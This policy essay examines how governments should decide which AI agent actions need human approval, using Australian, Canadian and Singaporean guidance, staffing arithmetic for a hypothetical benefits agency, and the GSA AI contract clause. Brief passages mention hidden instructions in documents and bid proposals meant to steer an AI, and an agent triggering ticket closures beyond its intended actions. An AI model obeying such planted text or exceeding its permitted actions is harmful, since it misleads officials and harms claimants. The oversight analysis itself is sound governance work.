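Laws on human oversight mostly leave organisations to decide which of an agent's actions must wait for a person. The usual procedure is to decide whether to use an agent at all, list the actions it could take, and rate each one by harm, reversibility and sensitivity. The organisation then chooses how to control each action: prior approval, live monitoring, checking a sample afterwards, or prohibition. Guidance from Australia, Canada and Singapore broadly supports this approach, but the three governments differ on whether an official must make the final decision. In a large benefits agency, that requirement can change the number of reviewers from ten to over a hundred.

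### Whether to use an agent at all

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* sets conditions that a department must meet before it considers using an agent. The department must have defined the intended outcomes and the limits on the agent's decisions, somebody must be accountable, and staff must be able to test, monitor and manage the risks for as long as the system runs. Departments should also try agents on low-risk internal work before using them for anything with a higher impact.

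IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, points out that software with fixed steps suits some tasks better than an agent. Handling rent increases in the housing office is partly such a task. Once somebody has entered the new rent, a formula gives the award, and an agent would only add a chance of error. An agent might still help with reading leases, which arrive in many formats.

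In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch complain that too many American state leaders work out how to introduce AI before establishing whether they should. AI systems already make decisions about benefits, including food assistance and disability payments, that can affect tens of millions of low-income Americans.

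### Listing what the agent could do

The list of actions should come from the agent's permissions, because a description of its job covers only what people expect it to do. IMDA calls the range of possible actions the "action-space", which depends on the agent's tools and what it may do with them. An agent that can only read a database can't corrupt it. But a "computer use" agent operates a screen, mouse and keyboard as an employee would, so it can do anything its user account allows.

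Other systems may also react to what the agent does. The Government of Canada gives the example of an agent that drafts replies to service requests and routes them to staff. In the ticketing system, some reply and routing actions automatically mark a request as resolved. During a surge in demand, the agent begins to trigger these closures, and some clients receive incomplete service. A list of the agent's intended actions would have included drafting and routing, but not closing requests.

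### Rating each action

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of research priorities from an international group of AI safety experts. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles. The last, human oversight, is that people should make decisions at defined intervention points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

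Risk depends on how bad a mistake would be and how likely it is, and IMDA lists factors for each. A mistake does more damage if the agent works in a field with little tolerance for error, or can change records as well as read them. A mistake is more likely if the agent plans its own steps, performs a complicated task or reads material from outside the organisation, which may contain hidden instructions.

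Organisations should judge whether an action can be reversed from the point of view of the person affected. A benefits agency can correct a missed payment in its own accounts the next morning, but by then the claimant may have been unable to pay the rent.

Sensitivity matters even for actions that change nothing. Suppose an agent whose memory lasts from one case to the next reads a file containing the secret address of someone who has fled a violent partner. Reading the file doesn't alter the database, but the address could later turn up in a letter to the wrong person.

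Dayos, a company that automates business software, uses an IT support agent for requests from its own staff. IMDA describes how Dayos scored each type of request for severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review every step.

- About 60% of requests, such as password resets, were low in severity and fully reversible. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks.
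- For another 30%, such as repairing a failed connection between two systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve.
- The agent may not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

The Dayos example clearly illustrates the method, but it doesn't establish that the tiers are right, because IMDA reports the money saved and no error rates. The boundaries also look fragile. Dayos puts "access requests" in the lowest tier and "permission modifications" in the highest, though in many offices they are the same thing. If an action could do serious harm and nobody can realistically review it, the organisation should prohibit it rather than treat the difficulty of review as a reason to let the agent proceed alone.

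### Choosing the form of oversight

The table applies these ratings to a hypothetical benefits agency, whose agent takes new claims from application to payment.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Reversible for the claimant? | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the claimant's file | Usually low, but the contents are sensitive | No, once information has leaked | Access to open claims only; later sampling of the access log |
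| Ask for a missing document | Low, unless a deadline follows | Usually | Later sampling |
| Pay an award under the standard rules | Moderate | Partly | Live monitoring of totals; later sampling |
| Refuse, reduce or stop an award | High | With difficulty | Prior approval |
| Change the claimant's bank details | High | Rarely | Prohibited |
| Delete a record | High | No | Prohibited |

Of these controls, only prior approval and prohibition reliably stop a mistake before it reaches the claimant. IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, since an approver is unlikely to read through a long log. For a complicated case the approver may need to edit the agent's plan, and for a high-risk action the organisation can require a written reason. If no approver is available, the system should refuse the action by default.

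Live monitoring works only if a person can react in time. Nobody can follow thousands of claims as an agent processes them, but an officer can notice that refusals have doubled since nine o'clock and pause the agent.

Later sampling has a different purpose. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which people study many results and then change the system. Reviewing a sample of last week's awards is systemic oversight. It will come too late for most of the people already affected, but it may lead the agency to fix the agent.

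The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) accepts lighter oversight for lower-risk processing, as long as the organisation still defines and documents it.

### What is mandatory and what is advice

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) published an addendum on agents to the government's AI technical standard on 4 June. Its numbered criteria use "must" or "should", and those on oversight of the whole system use "must". Agencies must make a human accountable for decisions that result from agents (AGT.1.1) and keep a human in the loop or on the loop (AGT.1.2). They must also define the agent's goals, task order, guardrails and fail-safes (AGT.3.1 to 3.4).

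The criteria for deciding which actions need a person are weaker. The Digital Transformation Agency says only that agencies "should" list the agent's tools and maintain approvals for high-impact ones (AGT.3.5), and "should" attach escalation and human review to decision points (AGT.3.6). AGT.1.2 mentions intervention in irreversible or high-risk actions, but apparently as an explanatory note, and in the parent standard the agency treats such notes as optional unless they specify otherwise. An agency could therefore meet the "must" criteria on oversight by having someone watch a screen, without requiring any approvals.

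Even "must" only describes what an agency has to do to meet the standard, and when the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) launched that standard, it only "encouraged" agencies to apply it. The parent standard also excludes "automated decision-making" but includes AI products for administrative decision-making. An agency whose agent decides claims by itself would have to work out which description applies.

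The Government of Canada's guide for agents is advisory, but it is more specific. It recommends a confirmation step whenever an agent sends, publishes or approves something, spends money, or updates a record, unless the expected impact is demonstrably low and the action is also trivially reversible. The government also wants public servants to make the final decisions in many federal settings.

A separate Canadian instrument, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, is binding. It sorts administrative decisions into four levels by their impact, including how long the impact lasts and how hard it is to reverse. A system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but Levels III and IV require specific points for human intervention during the process, and "the final decision must be made by a human". Departments should check the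 current text because the wording may have changed. Officials planned to publish the results of a further review in late spring 2025, according to GCcollab's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a page on the Canadian government's wiki.

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive still applies when an official is involved. For example, it covers software that recommends approving or refusing a benefit, even if an officer makes the decision. In the United States, by contrast, the OPM memo on hiring gives agencies an incentive to add a reviewer, because an official's independent review can take a tool out of the high-impact category.

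Conventus Law, a legal news site, describes Singapore's voluntary framework as an addition to the country's non-binding instruments. IMDA suggests requiring a person's approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything above a limit the user has set. Its high-stakes examples include final decisions in "high-risk domains" such as healthcare and law. The examples don't mention benefits, but a benefits agency would find it hard to argue that refusing someone benefits is less serious.

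The Singapore Consensus is not binding. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", and their oversight principle doesn't cover whether officials should make final decisions.

| Guidance | Force | When a person acts | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian addendum | "Must" and "should" criteria, in a standard that agencies are encouraged to apply | In or on the loop; approvals for high-impact tools recommended | An agent may, with a person accountable |
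| Canadian guide on agents | Advice | Before most changes to a system or record | Public servants, in many settings |
| Canadian directive | Binding on most federal departments | At set points, for Levels III and IV | A person at Levels III and IV |
| Singaporean framework | Voluntary | Before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and above user-set limits | A person, in high-risk domains |
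| Singapore Consensus | Scientific statement | At points set by risk, reversibility and sensitivity | Not addressed |

Britain has been loosening its rules on final decisions. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, explains that decisions on welfare benefits have a legal effect, so fully automated ones were tightly restricted. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lifts most of these restrictions, except where the decision uses specially protected data such as health information. Claimants can still ask for human intervention and contest the result. Shoosmiths concludes that the law no longer necessarily requires a human before the decision, though one arguably remains key to reviewing it afterwards. Decisions on disability benefits would normally depend on health data, so the stricter rules would still apply.

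### A benefits agency with ten reviewers

Suppose the agent in the benefits agency handles 4,000 cases a day and takes 25 actions on each, which makes 100,000 actions a day. It proposes to refuse 200 of the claims. Each reviewer can spend six hours a day on reviews.

| What people review | Time for each | Hours a day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action (100,000) | 20 seconds | 556 | 93 |
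| Every final decision (4,000) | 12 minutes | 800 | 134 |
| Proposed refusals (200) and 2% of other cases (76) | 12 minutes | 55 | 10 |

Approving every action is expensive and a poor way to examine a claim. The reviewer spends a little over eight minutes on each claim, split into 25 fragments, and may never see it as a whole. Bengio and colleagues report that Microsoft, in a response to a US government consultation, argued for sending people only the higher-impact or uncertain actions, while Perplexity and Anthropic warned of approval fatigue. These companies sell AI products and benefit when customers require fewer approvals, but the arithmetic supports their argument.

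The third arrangement concentrates review on the decisions most likely to hurt someone. Reviewing 200 refusals takes 40 hours, and checking 76 of the other 3,800 cases adds about 15 hours. Ten people can do this, though that number doesn't allow for leave or training.

The Australian criteria would allow the agency to use this arrangement. In Canada, a person would have to decide all 4,000 cases if the agency's impact assessment placed these decisions at Level III. At 12 minutes each, that would require 134 reviewers, 124 more than the selective plan. The agency could use fewer reviewers if they spent only a minute or two on each easy award, but then it would have to show that officials were still making the decisions.

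Singapore's IMDA lists making payments and sending communications as examples of irreversible actions, so on a literal reading all 3,800 awards would need approval before payment. The agency could partly meet this requirement by holding the day's payments and letters until the evening, when an officer would look at the totals and the outliers before releasing them. This is much weaker than checking each claim, but it gives staff several hours in which mistakes are still easy to undo. Bengio and colleagues cite a similar recommendation from Google Cloud to bundle an agent's actions so that staff can reverse them as a unit.

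### Small steps and misrouted cases

Reviewing refusals protects claimants only if every harmful outcome reaches the reviewers as a refusal. Suppose the agent misreads a scanned payslip and marks it as missing. The case system sends a reminder, waits 30 days and closes the claim. The family gets no money, but no reviewer sees the case because the agent never proposed a refusal. The agent might also mistake fortnightly pay for weekly pay, record double the claimant's real income and award too little. The agency would count that case as an approval, so reviewers would not see it either.

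IMDA warns that an early mistake can grow as later steps build on it. In its example, an invented stock figure leads a supply-chain agent to order far too much or too little. In a benefits claim, the most dangerous steps are probably the early, routine ones that record income, household size and dates. An ordinary program can check those details against payroll and population records and stop the case if they don't match.

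The agency should also define the review queue by what happens to the claimant. The queue should include claims that the system closes, suspends or leaves undecided for too long, and awards that fall sharply. This will add to the 200 cases, but the agency can't know by how many until it counts them.

Misrouting is harder to deal with. If the agent decides which cases are routine, it also decides what the reviewers see. Suppose it wrongly treats 1% of the 3,800 cases as routine. Then 38 people a day miss a review they should have had, and a 2% sample will include, on average, fewer than one of them. Where possible, fixed rules should sort the cases, using facts such as a disputed debt or a recent change in the household. The agent should be able to add a case to the queue when it is uncertain, but never remove one. The Government of Canada regulates this sorting because it counts triage of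 applications by machine-defined complexity as part of the decision.

A random sample is useful for estimating how often the agent goes wrong, but it does little to protect any particular claimant. If a fault affects five claims a day, the first affected case to reach a reviewer in a 2% sample will on average be the fiftieth, after about ten working days, and the reviewer still has to recognise the error. The agency can improve on this without hiring anyone, because its ten reviewers have 60 hours a day and the plan uses about 55, which leaves time for roughly 24 more cases. It should choose these deliberately, for instance from claims that are waiting for a document the claimant says they have sent.

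These weaknesses aren't a good reason to go back to 100,000 approvals. A reviewer with 20 seconds to look at "payslip missing" would probably approve it, because finding the mistake means opening the scan. But the weaknesses do mean the agency should be honest about what its ten reviewers can do when they see about 276 cases a day. If the agency makes them answer for all 4,000, it gives them responsibility without the power to prevent harm, which is how Gaube and colleagues describe an illusion of human control.

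### Relaxing approvals as a record builds

Graduated autonomy means starting an agent under close supervision and removing approvals as it proves reliable. Bengio and colleagues want autonomy to be "earned rather than granted by default", and ask developers to use data on the agent's performance to decide when to relax approvals. The Government of Canada also expects permissions to widen as confidence and experience grow. Neither gives a threshold, whereas Utah's pilot of AI prescribing loosens doctors' review after set numbers of prescriptions.

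The principle is sensible, partly because people relax their supervision anyway. Bengio and colleagues cite measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users more often let agents act without approval, but also interrupted them more often. A formal process at least makes the organisation write down what it is giving up and why.

A good record alone may not be enough. IMDA describes how the drug company MSD sorts its agents into five levels of agency. For the highest levels, MSD also requires technical controls that enforce its policies while the agent runs, and is putting these in place before enabling that much autonomy. This is wise, because a good record covers only situations the agent has already met, while a technical limit also applies in new ones.

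### What record would be enough

A high approval rate isn't enough evidence that an agent is reliable, because officers who had stopped reading the requests would produce the same rate. IMDA treats a low rate of overrides, or very quick responses, as a possible sign of rubber-stamping. Having people work out the answer themselves gives better evidence, and the Government of Canada recommends that experts occasionally do the agent's tasks by hand and compare the results.

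The agency also needs to check enough cases. If the agent makes a serious error in a proportion *p* of cases, the chance that a random sample of *n* cases contains none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To be reasonably confident that serious errors affect fewer than one case in 1,000, the agency therefore needs to check about 3,000 cases and find no serious errors. At 76 cases a day, that takes 40 working days. For one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 cases, which takes more than a year and a half.

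The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every serious error in the cases they check. If they catch only half, 3,000 clean cases support only a claim that the serious error rate is at most one in 500. The agency must therefore measure how often reviewers catch serious errors before it can interpret its record.

The agency must then decide what error rate it can accept, and it can't do so from statistics alone. Even one serious error in 1,000 would affect nearly four households a day across 3,800 daily awards. If the agency let the agent refuse claims alone at the same error rate, the agent would wrongly refuse one household every five working days. I expect most agencies to keep a person on refusals however good the agent's record becomes, and in some places the law will require it.

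## Writing oversight into a government contract

An agency that has a person review refusals still depends on its vendor. The agency must oversee the agent, but the vendor usually controls the reviewer's screen, the logs, the timing of model updates and access for testing. If the contract doesn't cover these, the agency may have to buy them later from a vendor that knows how expensive switching would be.

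Few contracts seem to cover oversight terms well. *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) analysed state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate, 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. Counting provisions is a crude measure, since one precise clause can be more effective than ten vague ones. But some of these contracts run for a decade or more, and states often adopt a contract that another state negotiated, so a missing term can affect many agencies for years.

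### How the GSA clause changed during 2026

The US General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy through, and it spent much of 2026 writing standard terms for AI. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required the contractor to "provide a means for the Government to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". That wording is broad enough to cover either a control that blocks a payment or an email address for complaints. The draft was more specific about agents, which had to summarise their intermediate steps and decision points, explain why they sent a request to one model rather than another, and link to their sources.

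GSA released this draft on 6 March with an update to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. The draft drew immediate objections, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). It covered AI of every kind, banned foreign systems, and prohibited a system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of contractors, thought the definition of AI was far too broad. It pointed to California, which narrowed a draft privacy rule to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions after critics warned that the draft would cover spreadsheets and calculators. Under the narrower wording, as with the OPM memo on hiring, a nominal reviewer could keep a tool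 outside the rule.

GSA published the second draft on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), with comments due by 3 August. GSA narrowed the clause to large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots and most current agents. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several concessions to vendors, including an exemption for trade secrets and a chance to fix a breach before GSA terminates the contract for cause.

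GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. At the end of September it issued the final wording as a "class deviation", which lets an agency depart from its published regulations before completing formal rulemaking. Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, sets out how these deviations work. Contracting officers, the officials who sign for the government, could use the new wording immediately and had to use it in new solicitations from 19 October. They may add it to an existing contract, but must give the contractor something of value in return, so an agency with an older contract can't assume the clause applies. The deviation lasts until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulations, and GSA had set no date for that.

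### What the final clause requires

*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agentic system or a similar product in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data. An older statistical model that scores benefit claims for fraud would fall outside it, though such a model may affect claimants more than a chatbot does. The clause also generally exempts AI that a contractor uses only in its internal systems. Where the clause applies, it overrides conflicting terms of service, including those that users accept by clicking.

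Its provisions on agents mainly concern records. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post that advises private buyers to borrow from the clause, says the contractor must supply a summary of the agent's recorded intermediate actions, its choices between models, the sources it retrieved, and access by human reviewers. The agency must be able to obtain this, together with an administrative audit trail, through a documented software interface. The duty covers only functions that the system performs and records, so a vendor whose agent logs very little has few records to supply unless the agency specifies the log in its own order.

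GSA warned that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". A benefits agent might summarise a step as "income verified" after misreading the payslip, so a reviewer also needs the payslip and the figure the agent took from it. The entry on human reviewers wouldn't prove that an official had reviewed a refusal, because it probably refers to vendor staff who looked at government data. The first draft required vendors to log that access.

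Before replacing a model, the contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to let the agency try the successor alongside it, for at least 30 calendar days if the new version is major and 15 if it is minor. In 30 days, the hypothetical benefits agency, which checks 76 random cases a day, would check about 1,600. Even if it found no serious errors, it could conclude only that they affect no more than about one case in 530. It would do better to keep 3,000 past cases whose answers officers have already settled and run them all through the successor on the first day.

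Some changes don't involve a new model name. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes the output worse. The seven days begin when the contractor identifies the change, which may be well after it took effect. At 4,000 cases a day, the benefits agency could process 20,000 cases in that week before the notice was due.

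When a contractor builds on a model that another company controls, as many do, it need only pass on that company's retirement notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor. In a current example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September that one of its Claude models would retire on 30 November. An agency that heard a week later would have had less than eight weeks to test the replacement and retrain its reviewers.

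The government may also run its own automated tests on the version of the system that its users have, and may suspend use at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor resolved performance problems. These contractual rights are valuable, but whether an officer can halt the agent within a minute depends on software that the agency has to specify.

The clause doesn't appear to require a person to approve any action by an AI agent, or set a minimum rate at which reviewers must catch errors. Its tests cover the AI system but not the officer who is supposed to correct it. An agency that wants either requirement has to write it into the order.

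### Vendors' objections and the replies

Much of the argument over the clause was about politics. The final version dropped most of the language on "unbiased AI principles", and Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah". Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, also quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. McSherry was uneasy that the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content", because nobody knows exactly what that means. She is right to worry, since an agency that can suspend a system at any time should have to state what the system did wrong in terms that a vendor can check.

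On cost, the Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), which represents government contractors, asked for a phased introduction and lighter compliance work. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, warned that parts of the final clause could still deter technology companies from selling to the government, and Palantir had wanted GSA to withdraw the proposal. GSA replied that it had reduced duplicate work and made the terms more workable for commercial products. For example, if a required record-keeping function doesn't exist when the contract is awarded, the vendor may use an interim method while it makes its best efforts to build the function.

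Providing logs and test access is a real expense for vendors, particularly for a small company that sells the same product to every customer. An agency can ask for a separate price for them, then decide whether the agent is still worth buying. If a vendor needs expensive new software to record who approved a refusal, that expense is part of the cost of using its agent for refusals.

Trade secrets are less of an obstacle to oversight than vendors sometimes suggest. To check a refusal, the agency needs to know who approved it, when, and what was on the screen, but it doesn't need the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves). Testing causes a harder dispute, because GSA's first draft let the government keep its test cases and methods secret. A vendor could then lose work over a test it had never seen, but if it saw the cases in advance, it could tune its product to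 pass them. After each round, the agency could show the vendor the cases its product failed, then replace them with new ones.

Vendors also resisted liability for parts of a system that other companies make. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote to GSA. The final clause partly follows this advice, because the main contractor passes the terms on only to subcontractors that handle government data. The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause, but only has to use its best efforts to vet those subcontractors.

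GSA also set a cap, 25% of the affected order, on what a contractor owes for decommissioning a system after termination for cause. On a $4 million order, that is $1 million. The cap applies to the cost of removing the system, so an agency that wants the vendor to pay for correcting wrongly refused claims should include a separate term.

### Other standard terms

GSA's clause overlaps with M-25-22, the White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI. For example, Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* notes that the clause's ban on training language models with government data is consistent with the memorandum. Buyers elsewhere can use model clauses from Europe and Australia, and a standard from the IEEE, an engineering association.

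| Document | Status | Use for oversight |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 (2025) | Binding on most US federal agencies, for solicitations since autumn 2025 | Calls for terms on continued testing, on notice before the vendor adds AI features, and on the practices that M-25-21 requires for high-impact AI |
| EU model contractual clauses for AI (updated March 2025) | Voluntary | A full version for high-risk systems, with an oversight duty modelled on Article 14, and a lighter version for other systems |
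| Australian model AI clauses (second version) | Templates for agencies to adapt | Separate terms for sellers who use AI to deliver a service and sellers who supply an AI system |
| IEEE 3119-2025 | Voluntary standard | A procedure for defining the problem, evaluating vendors, negotiating the contract and monitoring it |

M-25-22 calls for notice before a change, which protects claimants better than GSA's notice seven days afterwards. The Australian clauses are useful where a contractor's own staff use AI to do the work, since GSA's clause largely leaves that out. The European clauses are the closest to an oversight requirement that a buyer could copy, but by design they omit acceptance, payment and liability. If a city attached them to a contract without those terms, the vendor would have a duty to provide oversight but there would be no agreed consequence for failing to do so. They also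 predate the 2026 changes to the AI Act, so a buyer should check for a newer edition.

### What to ask for at each stage

The specification should list the outcomes that must wait for a person, the powers that person needs, and the events the system must log. It should also require the vendor to let the agency place known errors among real cases. Vendors can price these requirements while they are competing for the work. If the agency adds a requirement after the award, it has to submit a change request to a supplier that no longer faces competition.

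When comparing bids, the agency should watch its own staff use each product. It could give several officers the same set of past cases, some containing errors, and record how many errors they find with each product and how long they take. Documents about the model are a poor substitute for this test. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) describes what LLM vendors may have to disclose to federal buyers, including test results for bias and accuracy and any controls added by a reseller. Those disclosures help an agency choose a model, but they don't show whether an officer using the product would notice a misread payslip.

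Before making the main payment, the agency should run the acceptance test on the system as it will be used. Staff should try to issue a refusal without approval, stop the agent halfway through a claim, and retrieve the full record of a case from the previous week. Zava recommends fetching one of the agent's summaries during the pilot and checking it for omissions. A vendor's demonstration on a separate copy of the software doesn't count, because the permissions and settings may differ.

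Change control should cover new models, new instructions for the agent, wider permissions and redesigned review screens, because any of these can make errors more common or harder to see. The agency should receive notice beforehand, repeat the relevant tests, and have the right to refuse the change while the old version is still available. It should also keep its test cases on its own systems. Zava points out that OpenAI scheduled its evaluation dashboard to close on the day Anthropic's model was due to retire, so a customer who relied on both would have lost the old model and the testing tool together.

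At renewal, the agency has better evidence than any bidder could offer, because it can check how often officers changed the agent's proposals, how many planted errors they caught, and whether the vendor reported changes on time. It needs to examine this record well before the option date, because an agency with no time to find another supplier will renew however poor the record is. A ten-year contract should have several option dates.

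The contract's exit terms have to account for both data deletion and appeals. GSA's clause requires the contractor to permanently delete government data when the contract ends, including backups and any model it has fine-tuned for the government, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. Claimants may still need those records for an appeal, so before allowing the deletion, the agency should export the logs in an open format and check that it can read them without the vendor's software.

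### When officials use AI to evaluate bids

Officials may also use AI to compare bids, which is a separate problem because the official then oversees a tool that influences who gets public money. In late October 2026, no federal acquisition rule covered this, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). Industry and lawyers were pressing the FAR Council, which writes the government-wide purchasing rules, to set standards.

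Under section 15.308 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the official who selects the winner in a negotiated competition must still exercise independent judgment and document the decision. PubKGroup, a publisher of government contracting news, argues that an AI model's "reasoning" trace probably can't serve as that documentation, because studies show that a trace doesn't necessarily relate to the final output. It adds that agencies tend to lose bid protests when they haven't documented how they decided. The recent case it cites illustrates this general duty but involved no alleged misuse of AI, so it doesn't settle how the duty applies to AI.

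Until there is a rule, the safest course is for evaluators to read the proposals and write down their own findings before they see the AI's. The tool can then look for things they missed, such as an unpriced item or a contradiction between two volumes. A person should confirm any defect before the agency excludes a bidder. Agencies should also keep the prompts and outputs, and check whether the company that makes the tool is bidding. A proposal may contain hidden text that instructs an AI to praise it, and an evaluator who relies on the AI's summary would never see that text.

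### Turning "a human in the loop" into a testable clause

Suppose a benefits agency's draft contract contains the sentence "the vendor shall ensure a human in the loop". The sentence doesn't specify who the human is or which decision they oversee, so the vendor could comply by having an employee approve the wording of reminder letters. The vendor also can't ensure that the agency's staff read what they approve. The following version is for the same agency, with example numbers that a buyer would have to adjust.

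| Element | Contract wording |
|---|---|
| Action | The system must not refuse, reduce, suspend or stop an award, or close an unpaid claim, until an officer whom the agency has authorised approves that outcome. Software permissions must enforce the wait, whatever the agent's instructions. |
| Powers | The officer can approve, change or reject the outcome, send the case for manual handling, and pause the agent on all cases. A pause takes effect within 60 seconds. The officer needs no agreement from the vendor. |
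| Information | The officer sees the original documents, the facts that the agent took from them, the rule it applied and any conflicting record. The agent's recommendation stays hidden until the officer enters a provisional view. |
| Measure | No outcome listed under "Action" takes effect without approval. In a random monthly sample of 200 cases, at least 198 screens show everything listed under "Information". |
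| Evidence | For every case, the system records what the officer saw, the provisional view, the final decision and the time of each step. The agency can export these records at any time in an open format, and can place known errors among the cases without alerting reviewers. |
| Remedy | If an outcome takes effect without approval, the vendor disables that action within one hour, lists all affected claims within two working days and pays for correcting them. A second breach within a year allows termination for cause. If the screens miss their target, the agency withholds 10% of the monthly fee until they meet it. |

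The agency can test most of this before it accepts the system, and an auditor can repeat the tests later. Hiding the recommendation gives the agency a record of the officer's judgment before the machine could influence it, but it takes extra time, and a vendor may object that it makes the product look slow.

The measure leaves out the share of wrong refusals that reviewers catch because the vendor doesn't hire the reviewers or set their workload. If the vendor had to guarantee their performance, it could fairly demand control over hiring and workload. When a reviewer misses an error because the screen omitted a document, the record will show that, and the remedy applies to the vendor. The agency should set its own minimum catch rate for the other wrong refusals and pause the agent if reviewers fall below it.

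The agency also has to provide the reviewers. It needs seven people to review its 200 proposed refusals a day. With only four, the backlog would grow by 80 refusals a day, even if the vendor met every term of the contract.

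## Staffing and running oversight in government

A contract can require software to wait for an officer's decision, but only the agency can make sure the officer is able to say no. The officer needs time, competence, information that hasn't passed through the AI system, authority to refuse, and protection from penalties for slowing the queue. Understaffed agencies are tempted to skimp on these, as Australia did in the 2010s when it sent hundreds of thousands of people demands for debts they didn't owe.

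### What an overseer needs

Arthur Sidney, a former chief counsel to a US congressman, argues in FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* that a reviewer can satisfy the formal requirement for human oversight without having the information, expertise, time or support needed to challenge the system. An agency has to provide these every working day, even when workloads are heavy.

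Suppose the hypothetical benefits agency has enough reviewers to spend 12 minutes on each of 200 proposed refusals a day. After a rent increase, the agent proposes 300 a day. If reviewers must clear the queue by evening, they have eight minutes for each case. It is safer to let the queue grow and make the agent pause, but claimants wait longer, and a family whose claim is stuck gets no money, just like a family wrongly refused. The agency should therefore decide in advance who gets an interim payment.

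Competent reviewers can do more than decide a claim without the agent. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, which advises the country's regulators on using AI, expects reviewers to know where they shouldn't trust a system's output and to be able to defend a decision without relying on what the AI suggested.

An officer reviewing an AI agent's work needs independent information because the agent's mistakes tend to be consistent. If it misreads a payslip, the same wrong income will appear in its summary, calculation and recommendation, which will seem to confirm one another. The officer needs to see the payslip itself, and sometimes to phone the employer.

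Officers have authority when their refusal to approve a case stands unless a manager overrules it in writing, under the manager's own name. Protecting officers from being penalised for careful review or disagreement is harder because most offices measure output. If one officer clears 40 cases a day and another clears 25 because she opens every document, appraising them on volume will encourage both to skim. Software can also discourage rejections, especially by tired officers, when approving takes one click and rejecting requires a form.

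| What is missing | How it appears in the records | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes per case fall as the queue grows | The extra cases were simpler |
| Competence | Officers' reasons repeat the agent's wording, and only one or two people ever disagree with it | Those people get the difficult cases |
| Independent information | Officers decide without opening the original documents | The decision turned on a fact that nobody disputes |
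| Authority | Managers often reverse officers who withhold approval | The officers misunderstood a new rule |
| Protection from penalties | Disagreements fall just before monthly targets are due, and the officers who disagree most get moved | Claims vary over the month, and staff move for other reasons |

An inspector should talk to the officers before drawing a conclusion, because there may be an innocent explanation. The inspector could ask when they last stopped a case and what happened to them afterwards.

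### American agencies without enough reviewers

Some officials doubt that they can supply such people at all. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told the FedInsider Innovation Summit in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable", because cuts had left the department without the staff or contract support. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas would instead have agents do the work and report back, with "minimal privileges, minimal role". They would run without a person only if the agency had a good risk management framework, had analysed its networks, and had a buffer zone between its internal systems and outside ones. The agency would monitor the networks and tools continuously.

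At the same event, Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer of US Customs and Border Protection, defended keeping a human in the loop. Phogat considers the security threat from AI real, and compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, because the adult is still responsible for the consequences.

Rojas is right that approvals protect no one if nobody has time to read the requests, and minimal privileges are sensible with or without approvals. But minimal privileges and network monitoring are mainly security controls. Minimal privileges limit the systems an agent can reach, and monitoring may reveal that it has connected to one it shouldn't. An agent with permission to change only open benefit claims can still underpay every claimant while its network traffic looks normal. Monitoring also takes staff to investigate the alerts. Phogat's analogy is a better argument for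 responsibility than for approving each action, since the adult would do more good by locking up the gun than by promising to watch the child.

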